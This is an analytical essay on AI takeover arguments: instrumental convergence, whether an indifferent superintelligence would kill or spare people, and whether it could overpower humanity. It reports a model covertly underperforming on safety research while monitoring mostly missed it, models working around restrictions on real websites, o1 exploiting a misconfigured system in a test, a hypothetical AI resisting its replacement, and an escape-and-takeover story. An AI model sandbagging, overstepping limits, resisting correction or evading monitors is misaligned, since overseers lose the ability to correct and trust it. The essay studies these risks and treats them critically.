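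In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times and measured how much of the error was the same on each attempt and how much varied at random. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more random their failures became, and in several settings larger models were less consistent than smaller ones. An AI that fails in a different way each time could still cause a serious accident, but it would struggle to carry out a sustained plot against people.

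*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) may be the most direct test of whether more capable models behave better. It first asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. Larger models knew more but were not more honest, which is roughly what you would expect if knowledge and honesty came from different parts of training. This is evidence against the idea that models will behave well simply because they become more capable, although it doesn't suggest that more capable models behave worse.

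OpenAI has reported one case in which a newer model behaved worse than an earlier one. According to *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it presented similar work as research on making AI more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap was associated with ethical doubts the model had, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. The model may therefore have had some scruples, but it did not state them openly, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the underperformance.

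*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a different kind of misconduct. Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites, and in most cases they worked around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and nothing in these incidents suggests a wish to harm anyone. The models seem to have pursued their tasks too hard, which is a nuisance in systems this limited but is also how the paperclip maximiser goes wrong.

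## Why an indifferent AI might kill people, and why it might spare them

A farmer who ploughs up a meadow kills the voles that live there, although he has nothing against them. According to step 4 of the argument, an AI with unfriendly goals might likewise kill people without having anything against them, if it stood to gain from killing them or from taking what they need to live, and had no sufficient reason to hold back.

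### Goals that help with almost any other goal

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis argues that some instrumental goals would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Similarly, someone packing for an unknown destination can be sure that money will be useful. If Bostrom is right, we can predict something about a superintelligence without knowing what it ultimately wants.

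Survival is one such goal. An AI whose goal is to count the sand on Boracay can't finish if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence. But a program that can copy itself doesn't depend on any particular machine, and it loses little when one copy disappears as long as the others still have the same goal. Bostrom therefore regards goal-content integrity, or keeping the same final goals, as more fundamental than survival.

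An AI would also benefit from more materials and from better technology, which would let it do more with what it had. Even an AI that cared only about what happened on Earth could use matter from elsewhere to build defences or computers for planning. Bostrom expects expansion to take very few resources once an AI can build self-copying spacecraft, since a single launch could eventually settle a large part of the observable universe. Extra resources might then be worth collecting even if they were only slightly useful.

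Bostrom discusses several limits to the thesis. New technology takes effort to develop, and an agent that can't turn raw materials into anything useful has little reason to hoard them. If rivals have already claimed everything within reach, a latecomer may have nowhere to expand. Even intelligence isn't always useful enough to justify the resources it requires. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its brain. The thesis is most plausible for an AI that has no serious rivals and a goal that extends far into the future. It also predicts what such an AI would seek, but not how it would get it. An AI that wanted security might kill its opponents, but it might also hide from them, or make itself so useful that nobody wanted to switch it off.

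### What an AI could gain by killing people

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI completely indifferent to people might see them as a threat. They could try to switch it off, and even if it were too powerful for that, people who had built one superintelligence could build another with different goals. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them forever while they tried to evade it. A commenter on his post disagrees, arguing that an AI that already had superhuman guards everywhere could assign several to each person with little extra effort. If that is right, people would be a serious threat mainly while the AI was still securing its position.

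People and their surroundings also contain matter and energy that the AI could use. Human bodies, and living things in general, are a small resource compared with the rest of the planet. Soares estimates from memory that burning the living matter on a square metre of the Earth would release about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area, and the AI could collect it only once. An indifferent AI would still have no reason to leave this fuel alone if it supplied more energy than it took to harvest. Sunlight would provide far more energy, and if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze.

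Industry could also kill people who had nothing the AI wanted. In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano calls this more plausible and more important than the loss of sunlight. Waste heat is one way it could happen. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose machines running on nuclear fusion doubled the world's energy use every year, a rate made up for illustration. After 13 years they would give off more heat than the Earth gets from the Sun, and the planet would be far too hot to live on. The AI could avoid this by growing more slowly or moving its factories into space, but it would need a reason to do so.

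### Modest goals

A paperclip maximiser can always use more metal and energy, so it has a reason to take the planet apart and to build industry on a scale that would kill people. An AI that wants only 32 paperclips could make them in a few minutes, but Bostrom points out that it might not stop there, because it could never be quite certain that it had made 32 good ones. It would keep using extra resources to check them for as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

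But taking those resources from people would usually be risky. Suppose the AI is 99.9999% sure of its paperclips, so more checking could raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. If people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of defeating it and melting the paperclips down, attacking them would lower its chance of success by about a thousand times more than the checking could raise it. It would do better to recount the paperclips without provoking anyone. Only an AI almost perfectly certain to win would have a reason to fight for such a small improvement.

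An AI with a modest goal could have a much stronger reason to fight if people were about to stop it. For example, an AI that wants to keep a reservoir at a certain level for fifty years might learn that its owners will replace it next month with a system that lets the level vary. If it does nothing, it will almost certainly fail, so it has a reason to act against the owners. It would have a reason to kill everybody else only if people in general were a threat, or if its best weapon couldn't spare bystanders.

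The need for resources and the side effects of industry are mainly reasons to worry about AIs with very large or unlimited goals, while the threat people pose to an AI matters for almost any goal that takes time. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that companies would not be satisfied with AIs that want little, even if building only those might avoid most of the danger. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would count that as a failure and build another.

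Yudkowsky's example of what companies build instead is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. OpenAI tested the model's hacking skills by asking it to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to output the text. Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on hard problems also trains it to be this persistent. The example is a good one, and Anthropic's more recent incidents on real websites are similar. However, o1 was persistent in completing a task that ended once it had the text. An AI can be this persistent without having a goal that more resources would always help it achieve.

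Yudkowsky also argues that a lazy AI might not stay lazy, because building a successor that isn't lazy could be the easiest way to get its work done. That is possible, but the AI could equally well do the work itself, and it might hesitate to build something powerful that it couldn't control.

### Whether the fear projects human ambition onto machines

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, objects that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Human intelligence evolved through competition, so it comes with a wish to dominate rivals and amass resources. Pinker thinks they project this "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence in general. An AI that nobody had bred to compete might be brilliant without wanting to rule anyone.

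Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. Bostrom agrees, and begins his paper by warning against attributing human passions to machines. Pinker's claim that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" is very close to the orthogonality thesis, and it counts just as much against expecting an AI to be kind. But instrumental convergence doesn't require a desire for power. The AI in charge of the reservoir resists its owners because they are going to change the water level, not because it has an urge to dominate them. Omohundro calls such instrumental goals "drives", but Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests a craving. Most adults file a tax return, he says, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

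Pinker separately rejects scenarios in which an AI does harm as a side effect of an innocent goal, such as flooding a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls them self-refuting because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant.

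The point about misunderstanding fails because the AI in these stories could know exactly what people meant and not care. The point about testing is stronger, since engineers do test their systems and would not give control of a real dam to an AI that had flooded a town in simulation. But tests are less useful against an AI that can tell when it is being tested, and companies under pressure from competitors may not wait for the results. Pinker's objection does defeat the crude story in which a machine seizes power simply because it is intelligent. It does not remove the instrumental reasons that an AI pursuing a long-term goal would have.

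### Trade and the price of a day's work

An AI might spare people because they are useful to it. The optimistic case on Econlib, an economics website, relies on comparative advantage, a principle made famous by the economist David Ricardo. Even if one party is better at everything, both gain when each specialises in the work where its advantage is greatest, or its disadvantage smallest, and trades with the other. An AI has limited computing power, so it might leave some jobs to people and use its computers for more valuable work.

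Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI server and a woman can each check crates of paperclips or design machine parts.

| | Crates checked per hour | Parts designed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI server | 1,000 | 100 |
| Woman | 50 | 1 |

The server is 100 times better than the woman at design but only 20 times better at checking crates, so she should check crates. In an eight-hour day she checks 400, which saves the server 24 minutes. In that time it can design 40 parts, whereas she could design only 8 in a full day. Any daily wage worth between 8 and 40 parts therefore leaves both better off.

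Her income may still be too low to live on. If the server uses one kilowatt, it needs 0.4 kilowatt-hours to design those 40 parts. If servers are cheap and energy is so scarce that it is the only cost that matters, the AI will never pay her more than the price of 0.4 kilowatt-hours for a day's work. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Even if she could turn electricity into food without any loss, her best possible wage would buy a sixth of what she needs, so she would starve even though trade could multiply her income by five.

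Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result in a general model of an economy where computers can do all valuable work. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does, and workers' share of national income approaches zero. Fortune (2026) reports a more hopeful part of the paper, in which much human work may never be automated because computers will be used for more important work. That would keep people employed but wouldn't ensure that they earned enough to buy food.

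Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains why the pay might fall so low. In its model, output depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* and land *W*:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Wages equal the extra output from one more worker. If AI multiplies both labour and capital by *s* while the amount of land stays the same, wages change by a factor of s⁻ᶜ. With c = 0.2 and a millionfold increase, they fall to about 6% of what they were. Technology could offset this by becoming 16 times as productive, and Epoch AI thinks progress may well keep wages up for many years. But technology must eventually approach physical limits, and land and energy will still be scarce. The article puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

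Epoch AI does not conclude that people will starve, since they could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity instead of wages, as some retired people live on savings. But that income depends on somebody enforcing property rights and tax laws, and an AI that had overpowered humanity would decide whether to respect them.

Comparative advantage also compares only trading with leaving each other alone, but an AI might be able to take what people have. Yudkowsky gives the example of European settlers in the Americas, who could gain more from the land than from the labour of the people living on it. They traded with Native Americans, often on a large scale, but also took their land. Similarly, it was no longer always profitable to feed horses once cars had replaced them. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could turn people's atoms into better trading partners. Trade is therefore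 a good reason to expect people to survive while an AI still needs them, but a weak one after that.

### A big solar system and a small act of mercy

Some optimists expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone because there is so much more matter and energy elsewhere. Yudkowsky agrees that sparing the Earth would take very little energy, but argues that an AI would still need a reason to do it. If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors and left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, it would lose only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it.

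An indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between the Earth and the rest of the solar system, since it can use both. The size of space makes the Earth less valuable to it, but even a small gain is worth taking if it has no reason not to. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. Eight billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

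This answers the argument from size, but it also shows how little concern an AI would need to spare people. Christiano guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies spend far more on protecting the environment, or respecting gods that many of their members don't believe in. If an AI's preferences are as untidy as ours, Christiano thinks it could easily care a little about the civilisation that made it.

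Ryan Greenblatt develops this argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping people alive would mainly delay the AI's industrial growth, probably by less than a month. Because the universe is expanding, a delay would put some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but he estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of everything it could eventually use. The people it spared might not have pleasant lives. The AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or store them as computer simulations of their brains, which would take even fewer resources.

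Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. That seems too strong for an AI that has learned from human writing, which is full of concern for human lives. Soares is more convincing when he says that an AI's slight concern could be for something other than us as we are. People who wanted to preserve nature might still redesign wild animals to suffer less, and an AI that cared about something like humans might replace us with that.

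Another problem is that an AI might care slightly about people and still spend nothing on them. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a commenter imagines valuing a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. Someone with these tastes would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than set aside 1% for apples. Similarly, the AI might find a better use for every galaxy than giving it to people.

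Suppose an AI gives 1,000 points to each star it can use and one point to each living person (numbers adapted from another reader). Eight billion people are then worth eight million stars. The AI would not kill them to gain the Sun, but it would if sparing them meant giving up a galaxy of 100 billion stars. That galaxy could be less than a billionth of the AI's total resources and still be worth more to it than everyone alive.

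Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of concern, a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however large the total turns out to be. He thinks few people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain an extra galaxy, even if they were fairly committed to maximising the good. This is probably true of people, and the main disagreement is over whether an AI would be similar. An AI that respects the wishes of beings that already exist is likely to spare people, since doing so would take so little of what it has. If people are only one of many things it values, the small share needed doesn't help them much, because the AI could use those resources for so many other things.

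Even an AI with the right kind of concern for people might kill them if it were impatient and cared a great deal about a month's delay. Competition between AIs could be a greater danger. If several were racing for resources, a few days' lead would add almost nothing to their combined total but might give one of them a much larger share. An AI that slowed down to spare people could therefore lose to one that didn't. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, but Soares expects a single AI to win too quickly for a long struggle to develop.

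### Other agents, and what people know

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them because others would punish it for killing them or reward it for sparing them. While people and other AIs had some power, mass killing could unite them against it. Greenblatt notes that sparing people might help an AI keep human allies during this period, and that successful coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Commenters object that coup leaders want a population to rule and foreign customers to sell to, whereas an AI might need neither. Fear of retaliation would fade as the AI became secure, unless it suspected there were equally powerful agents it hadn't met.

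A superintelligence might well suspect that it is in a simulation. Bostrom mentions that it could give some probability to being in one run by another superintelligence. Christiano suggests that a surviving civilisation could simulate AIs that falsely believe they have won, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI unsure whether its victory was real might then spare people as a precaution, since doing so would take few of its resources. It might also expect to meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humanity alive.

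These possibilities are hard to rule out, but they don't all favour us. Aliens might want different things, and one who was only curious about humans might offer more for an untouched recording of everyone's brain than for people living freely on Earth. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for people as death. But nobody has any evidence about the bidders, so this is a weak basis for either hope or fear.

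An AI might also keep people alive to learn from them. Humans are the only technological species anyone has observed, and studying them could help an AI predict others it might meet. Bostrom expects most intelligent agents to value information, but he points out that information has no instrumental value if it will never affect a decision. An AI could presumably learn most of what it wanted from records, brain scans and a small living population. It could also learn a lot from experiments that nobody would volunteer for. Curiosity is a reason to preserve some people, but not to preserve everyone or treat them well.

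### How often a takeover would end in extinction

Greenblatt combines these considerations into rough estimates that assume misaligned AIs take over. He attributes a 15% chance of extinction to industrial growth, 4% to AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5% to the takeover itself, since killing people might make it easier to win or to stay in power. The total is about 25%. He expects about half of all people to die on average, because many could die even if the species survived. In later comments, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people from 25% to about 35%.

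The figures depend heavily on whether an AI would care about people at all. Greenblatt originally thought it 85% likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either of its own or because others would pay it to. One reader who accepted the structure of his argument put the likelihood at no more than 10% to 15%. Nobody has data that could settle this, but an extinction estimate close to 100% requires confidence that all these motives will be absent or too weak, and the arguments for that are not nearly strong enough. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, and said he would find even a 10% risk unacceptable.

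## Whether superior intelligence is enough to overpower humanity

Step 5 of the argument is that a superintelligence could overpower humanity and stay in control. The argument needs this step because an AI with every reason to take the planet apart might still do no harm if people could stop it. People who accept this step usually start with cases in which a cleverer or better-equipped side won easily.

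### Animals, cavalry and guns

People are weaker than gorillas and slower than leopards, yet both animals now survive only where people let them. If intelligence gave humans this much control over every other large animal, an AI that exceeded our intelligence by a similar margin might gain the same control over us.

The comparison is good evidence that a gap in intelligence can lead to complete control, but humans took a very long time to gain it. Our species is about 300,000 years old and was fairly scarce for most of that time, although people in the late Stone Age were probably about as bright as we are. One clever man without tools would still do badly against a leopard. Humans won because there were many of them and they passed on what they learned. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, illustrates this with the castaways in the television comedy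 *Gilligan's Island*, who can't build a boat even with a brilliant professor among them. Cegłowski adds that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if stranded on a desert island.

An AI, though, could read most of what people have published, and it would start in a world full of laboratories and factories. It could skip nearly all of those 300,000 years, provided it could gain access to the factories.

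Transformer's *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around. A reader replied that human activity has endangered more than half of all primate species. This dispute is about what humans want. Monkeys can't control the outcome either way, and step 5 claims only that we would be in the same position with a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare a war against a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 fighting a modern army. Even brave, well-led horsemen could die without ever seeing who was shooting at them. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, one reason Yudkowsky and Soares give is that a superintelligence could use strategies drawn from science that nobody yet understands.

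A modern army would beat cavalry because it has better weapons, not because its officers are cleverer. If we sent those officers back to 1825 without any equipment, their knowledge of jet aircraft would be useless for decades, because nobody could make the alloys or the machine tools. Comparing a superintelligence to the modern army assumes that it has already built its weapons, and leaves open whether it could build them before anybody stopped it.

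They also compare humans facing a superintelligence to the Aztecs facing guns. But Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred men and few guns, and in 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital. He took it the following year with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of allies from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Better weapons helped him, but he could not have won without those allies. A superintelligence might likewise do better by recruiting people than by fighting them.

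### Speed, copies and six superpowers

A superintelligence would have some advantages that Cortés lacked. MIRI points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. A single thought may take an enormous number of switches, so a computer wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster. But Kraus accepts that machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people. At 1,000 times human speed, an AI would do nearly three years of thinking in a day.

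AI is also easy to copy. A surgeon takes about thirty years to raise and train, and her skill is lost when she retires. Copying a trained AI takes minutes, and the copy has all the original's skills. Giving an AI more computing power can be as simple as connecting more chips, whereas MIRI notes that the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. Copies of one system might also coordinate unusually well, because they would think alike and might have the same goals.

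In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "superpowers", areas in which an AI might far exceed people. The right-hand column below is this report's addition and lists what an AI would still need from the outside world.

| Superpower | What the AI would do well | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improve its own design | Chips, electricity and time for tests |
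| Strategising | Plan far ahead and outwit opponents | Accurate information about them |
| Social manipulation | Persuade people | Listeners who can deliver what it wants |
| Hacking | Exploit flaws in computer systems | Connected computers that control something useful |
| Technology research | Invent machines and materials | Laboratories and somebody to build things |
| Economic productivity | Earn money from skilled work | Customers, and sellers who accept its money |

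Bostrom thinks an AI with the first superpower could use it to acquire the others. That is plausible for the skills in the middle column. It is less plausible for the needs in the right column, because people could refuse to meet them. But a rich and well-connected AI would face few refusals if it offered people something they wanted.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, that AI might not need superpowers at all. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first AI of roughly human ability could then use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. With round figures of 10³⁰ operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy, and about 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, the number of copies that could run for a year is:

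10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10⁸

Karnofsky argues that about 300 million skilled AIs that never sleep would be a serious threat if they all wanted to take control from humanity, even if none of them was cleverer than a human expert. They could earn money, do research and find human allies until they controlled enough equipment that people could no longer shut them down.

The estimated number of copies depends heavily on how much computation training takes. If training took a ten-thousandth as much, the same calculation would give about 30,000 copies, closer to the size of a large company than a large country. The copies would also have to work together against people. Most would presumably have jobs that somebody was paying for, and a person or another program might be checking their work. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends less on how clever the AIs are than on whether they would conspire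 and whether anyone would notice.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters of their book to a story about an AI called Sable. Sable gets past its safeguards, escapes from its makers and runs unmonitored. It starts a pandemic and improves itself into a true superintelligence. Then it invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space.

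The story depends heavily on human failures. By the end of its training, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it just as carelessly. No country has meaningful AI regulations. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds these assumptions unrealistic today, and even less believable in a world with systems as capable as Sable.

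Collier identifies two further assumptions: that AI will leap rapidly from below human ability to far above it, and that a single AI will reach that level with no others able to counter it. She observes that even supporters of *AI 2027*, a fairly extreme forecast, expect several competing AIs to become more capable and more interested in power over years. People would then have many chances to catch them.

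One reply is that the details of the story hardly matter, just as people can predict that a chess program will beat a grandmaster without knowing how. Walsh finds this kind of argument annoying. In Information Age, he calls it a catch-22, since only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence would do, and compares it to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. The comparison may help the other side more than his own, because a dog's inability to imagine a bomb doesn't make it safe from one.

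The chess comparison has a different weakness, because our confidence in the program rests on its many past wins and on rules that give both players the same pieces. A perfect player with only a king will nearly always lose to a beginner who has a king and queen and knows how to checkmate with them. An AI in a data centre starts out controlling very little, and people control the rest. The story about Sable is meant to show how an AI could plausibly win from such a position, but Sable wins largely because its opponents make such bad decisions.

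### Clever beings that don't get their way

Kraus shares Walsh's objection that intelligence is not the same as power. Walsh imagines protests and lawsuits against paperclip factories, and suggests data centres as a present-day version of the paperclip story because, he says, people are increasingly pushing back against them. The example only partly supports his objection. Local opposition can stop a data centre from being built, but companies have kept building them very quickly because many other people want what the machines produce.

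Cegłowski said that the physicist Stephen Hawking, then one of the most brilliant people alive, could do nothing if his cat didn't want to get into its carrier. Hawking was disabled, but an AI on a server would also have to talk people into doing things for it. Cegłowski's other example was Einstein, who was strong and healthy but would have had to use force on a cat, which might have resisted fairly well.

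Hawking could presumably have asked someone else to catch the cat. Vets handle unwilling cats every day with towels and sedatives, and they usually succeed. The example does show that being far more intelligent than another creature doesn't guarantee that you can persuade it. But an AI would only need to persuade enough people to carry out physical tasks for it, and people respond to money and arguments much better than cats do.

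Idle Words also describes how Australian troops with truck-mounted machine guns set out in the 1930s to massacre emus that were damaging farms, and went home defeated after the birds scattered. The campaign did fail, but it involved only a handful of soldiers and two machine guns. The soldiers lost because they had a bad method and gave up after a few weeks. Western Australia later relied on bounties, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 of them in six months of 1934. Australia still has hundreds of thousands of emus, which is some evidence that extermination is hard, but humans have stayed in control of the country throughout.

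Cegłowski also had a room-mate, the smartest person he had ever met, who spent his time smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. This shows that great intelligence doesn't always come with ambition. The example is an objection to step 4, which concerns the AI's reasons for acting, not to step 5.

### Ten years of research in one

An AI that wanted new weapons, or merely its own power supply, would have to develop and build them. Thinking faster would help with only part of the work. Suppose a project takes people ten years, of which nine are spent thinking and one is spent on experiments. If an AI thinks 1,000 times faster but its experiments take as long as ours, the project takes:

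9 / 1,000 + 1 = 1.009 years

The nine years of thought shrink to about three days, but the whole project still takes just over a year, so it is only about ten times faster. Even infinitely fast thought could not get it below one year. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how much you gain from speeding up the rest.

The result depends on the original mix of thought and experiment, and on whether better thought also reduces the number of experiments.

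| Original project | What the AI changes | New total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years of thought, 1 of experiments | Thought is 1,000 times faster | 1.009 years |
| 5 years of thought, 5 of experiments | Thought is 1,000 times faster | 5.005 years |
| 9 years of thought, 1 of experiments | Thought is 1,000 times faster, and nine-tenths of the experiments are unnecessary | 0.109 years, or about 40 days |

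Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like the last row. According to Kraus, they argue that a superintelligence working in biochemistry would use advanced simulations and extract far more from existing data. It would design its technology with wide safety margins to work despite remaining uncertainty, and it would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that these methods could save a great deal of time, but doubts that they would make it easy to invent something like a self-copying microscopic factory, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

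An AI could perhaps skip most experiments if the underlying theory is good and the calculations are manageable. Engineers already test bridges on a computer before they build them. But reasoning can't reveal a fact that the available data don't contain. An AI could run many experiments at once, which helps if they are independent but not if each depends on the result of the last. Thinking faster also wouldn't shorten the two weeks a cell culture might need to grow.

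Cegłowski expected an AI to need a long childhood, because it would have to learn about the world by interacting with people at human speed. The evidence from existing AI is mixed. AI has learned some skills much faster than that. MIRI's example is AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human in three days, without seeing any human games. But Go can be played entirely inside a computer, and driving can't. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, reports that the taxi company Waymo spent more than a decade teaching its cars to drive before it opened a fully driverless service. The cars needed experience on real roads that simulators couldn't supply.

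AI research falls between the two, since its experiments run on computers but can be slow and expensive. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check METR's findings.

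Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, concludes in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that this rules out some economists' strong view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any such gain. He thinks the shortage could still become a problem later, which fits the arithmetic above. If a project takes nine years of thought and one year of experiments, doubling the speed of thought cuts the total from 10 years to 5.5, so experiments hardly seem to matter at first. They account for almost all the remaining time only once thought has become very fast.

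Some things are hard to predict even with perfect theory and enormous computing power. Small errors in weather measurements, for example, grow until they spoil the forecast. If errors doubled every two days, measuring everything 1,000 times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Wars and financial panics may be similar, since one person's decision can change what millions of others do. A plan to overpower humanity that depended on predicting such events months ahead could easily fail.

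A good plan would not depend on exact predictions. You can't predict the flight of a wasp, but you can usually keep it out of the kitchen by closing the window. A superintelligence could prepare for many possible outcomes and react to each faster than people could. Unpredictability would also make it harder for people to prepare their defences. So although unpredictability is a good reason to reject stories in which the AI foresees everything, it is a weaker reason to expect the AI to lose.

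An AI may also be able to wait. If its experiments take a year, or ten, the delay protects people only if they notice and act. An AI with a long-term goal could behave well in the meantime. Companies would probably give it more responsibility every year, and it might eventually run much of the economy without having to seize anything.

Waiting is also risky for the AI, though. Its makers may retrain it or replace it with a newer model that has different goals. They may also get better at detecting hidden goals, and competitors may overtake it. Waiting makes sense for an AI that expects to survive and keep its influence, or expects its successors to share its goals. An AI that expects its makers to retire it next year has to act early, while it is weaker, or give up.

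### Institutions and other AIs

Kraus points out that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of highly capable AI agents as well as billions of people, and many of them might want to prevent any single AI from taking over. Companies could have cheap, fast models read everything a more powerful AI wrote, looking for signs of malice. Tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories would also help, and none of these measures would require people to be as intelligent as the AI.

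Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to make the other AIs loyal either, so those AIs might conspire with each other and leave people out. Kraus answers that these systems might not have to be perfectly aligned to prevent a conspiracy on that scale.

How much protection other AIs would provide depends on how independent they were. Suppose, for illustration, that ten AIs learn of a plot and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten are copies of one model and make the same choice, that chance is 80%. A world with many AI agents could therefore be fairly safe if different developers had trained them in different ways, but much less safe if nearly all of them came from one company. Yudkowsky and Soares could add that AIs trained on similar text by similar methods may not be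 very independent even if they come from rival companies.

Human institutions have a similar weakness. An army can resist an AI only if its officers recognise the danger and agree on what to do. Governments are slow at both, and some would probably side with an AI that offered them an advantage over another country, as Cortés's allies sided with him. Institutions are a strong defence against an open attack, but a much weaker one against a system that people have chosen to depend on.

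### What AI had done by December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the proof was valid. When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their story, the ability to prove the hypothesis was one of the things that made Sable new.

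Claude had human help with the proof, however. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. His attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, Romero (2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

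The proof is very strong evidence of an ability to think but very weak evidence of power over the world, because mathematics can be done by thinking alone. It requires no laboratory or permission, and a computer can check the answer. Success in mathematics also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against inferring broad abilities from excellent performance on one type of task, though it also warns that obvious mistakes don't prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

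Intelligence translates into power much more directly in cryptography, because mathematics protects the secrets. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, through tests of unreleased models, they had each independently found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that protect internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the cryptographic methods. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and have not published their methods. The findings don't affect the newer standards that the US government has adopted to withstand quantum computers.

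This looks like a success for institutions. The companies told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings and moved up the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. But the timetable shows that delay can harm the defenders. Somebody has to find a weakness in the mathematics only once, while everyone who relies on the old system has to replace it machine by machine. In this case, the slow, practical work that is supposed to hold back a superintelligence falls mostly on the defenders.

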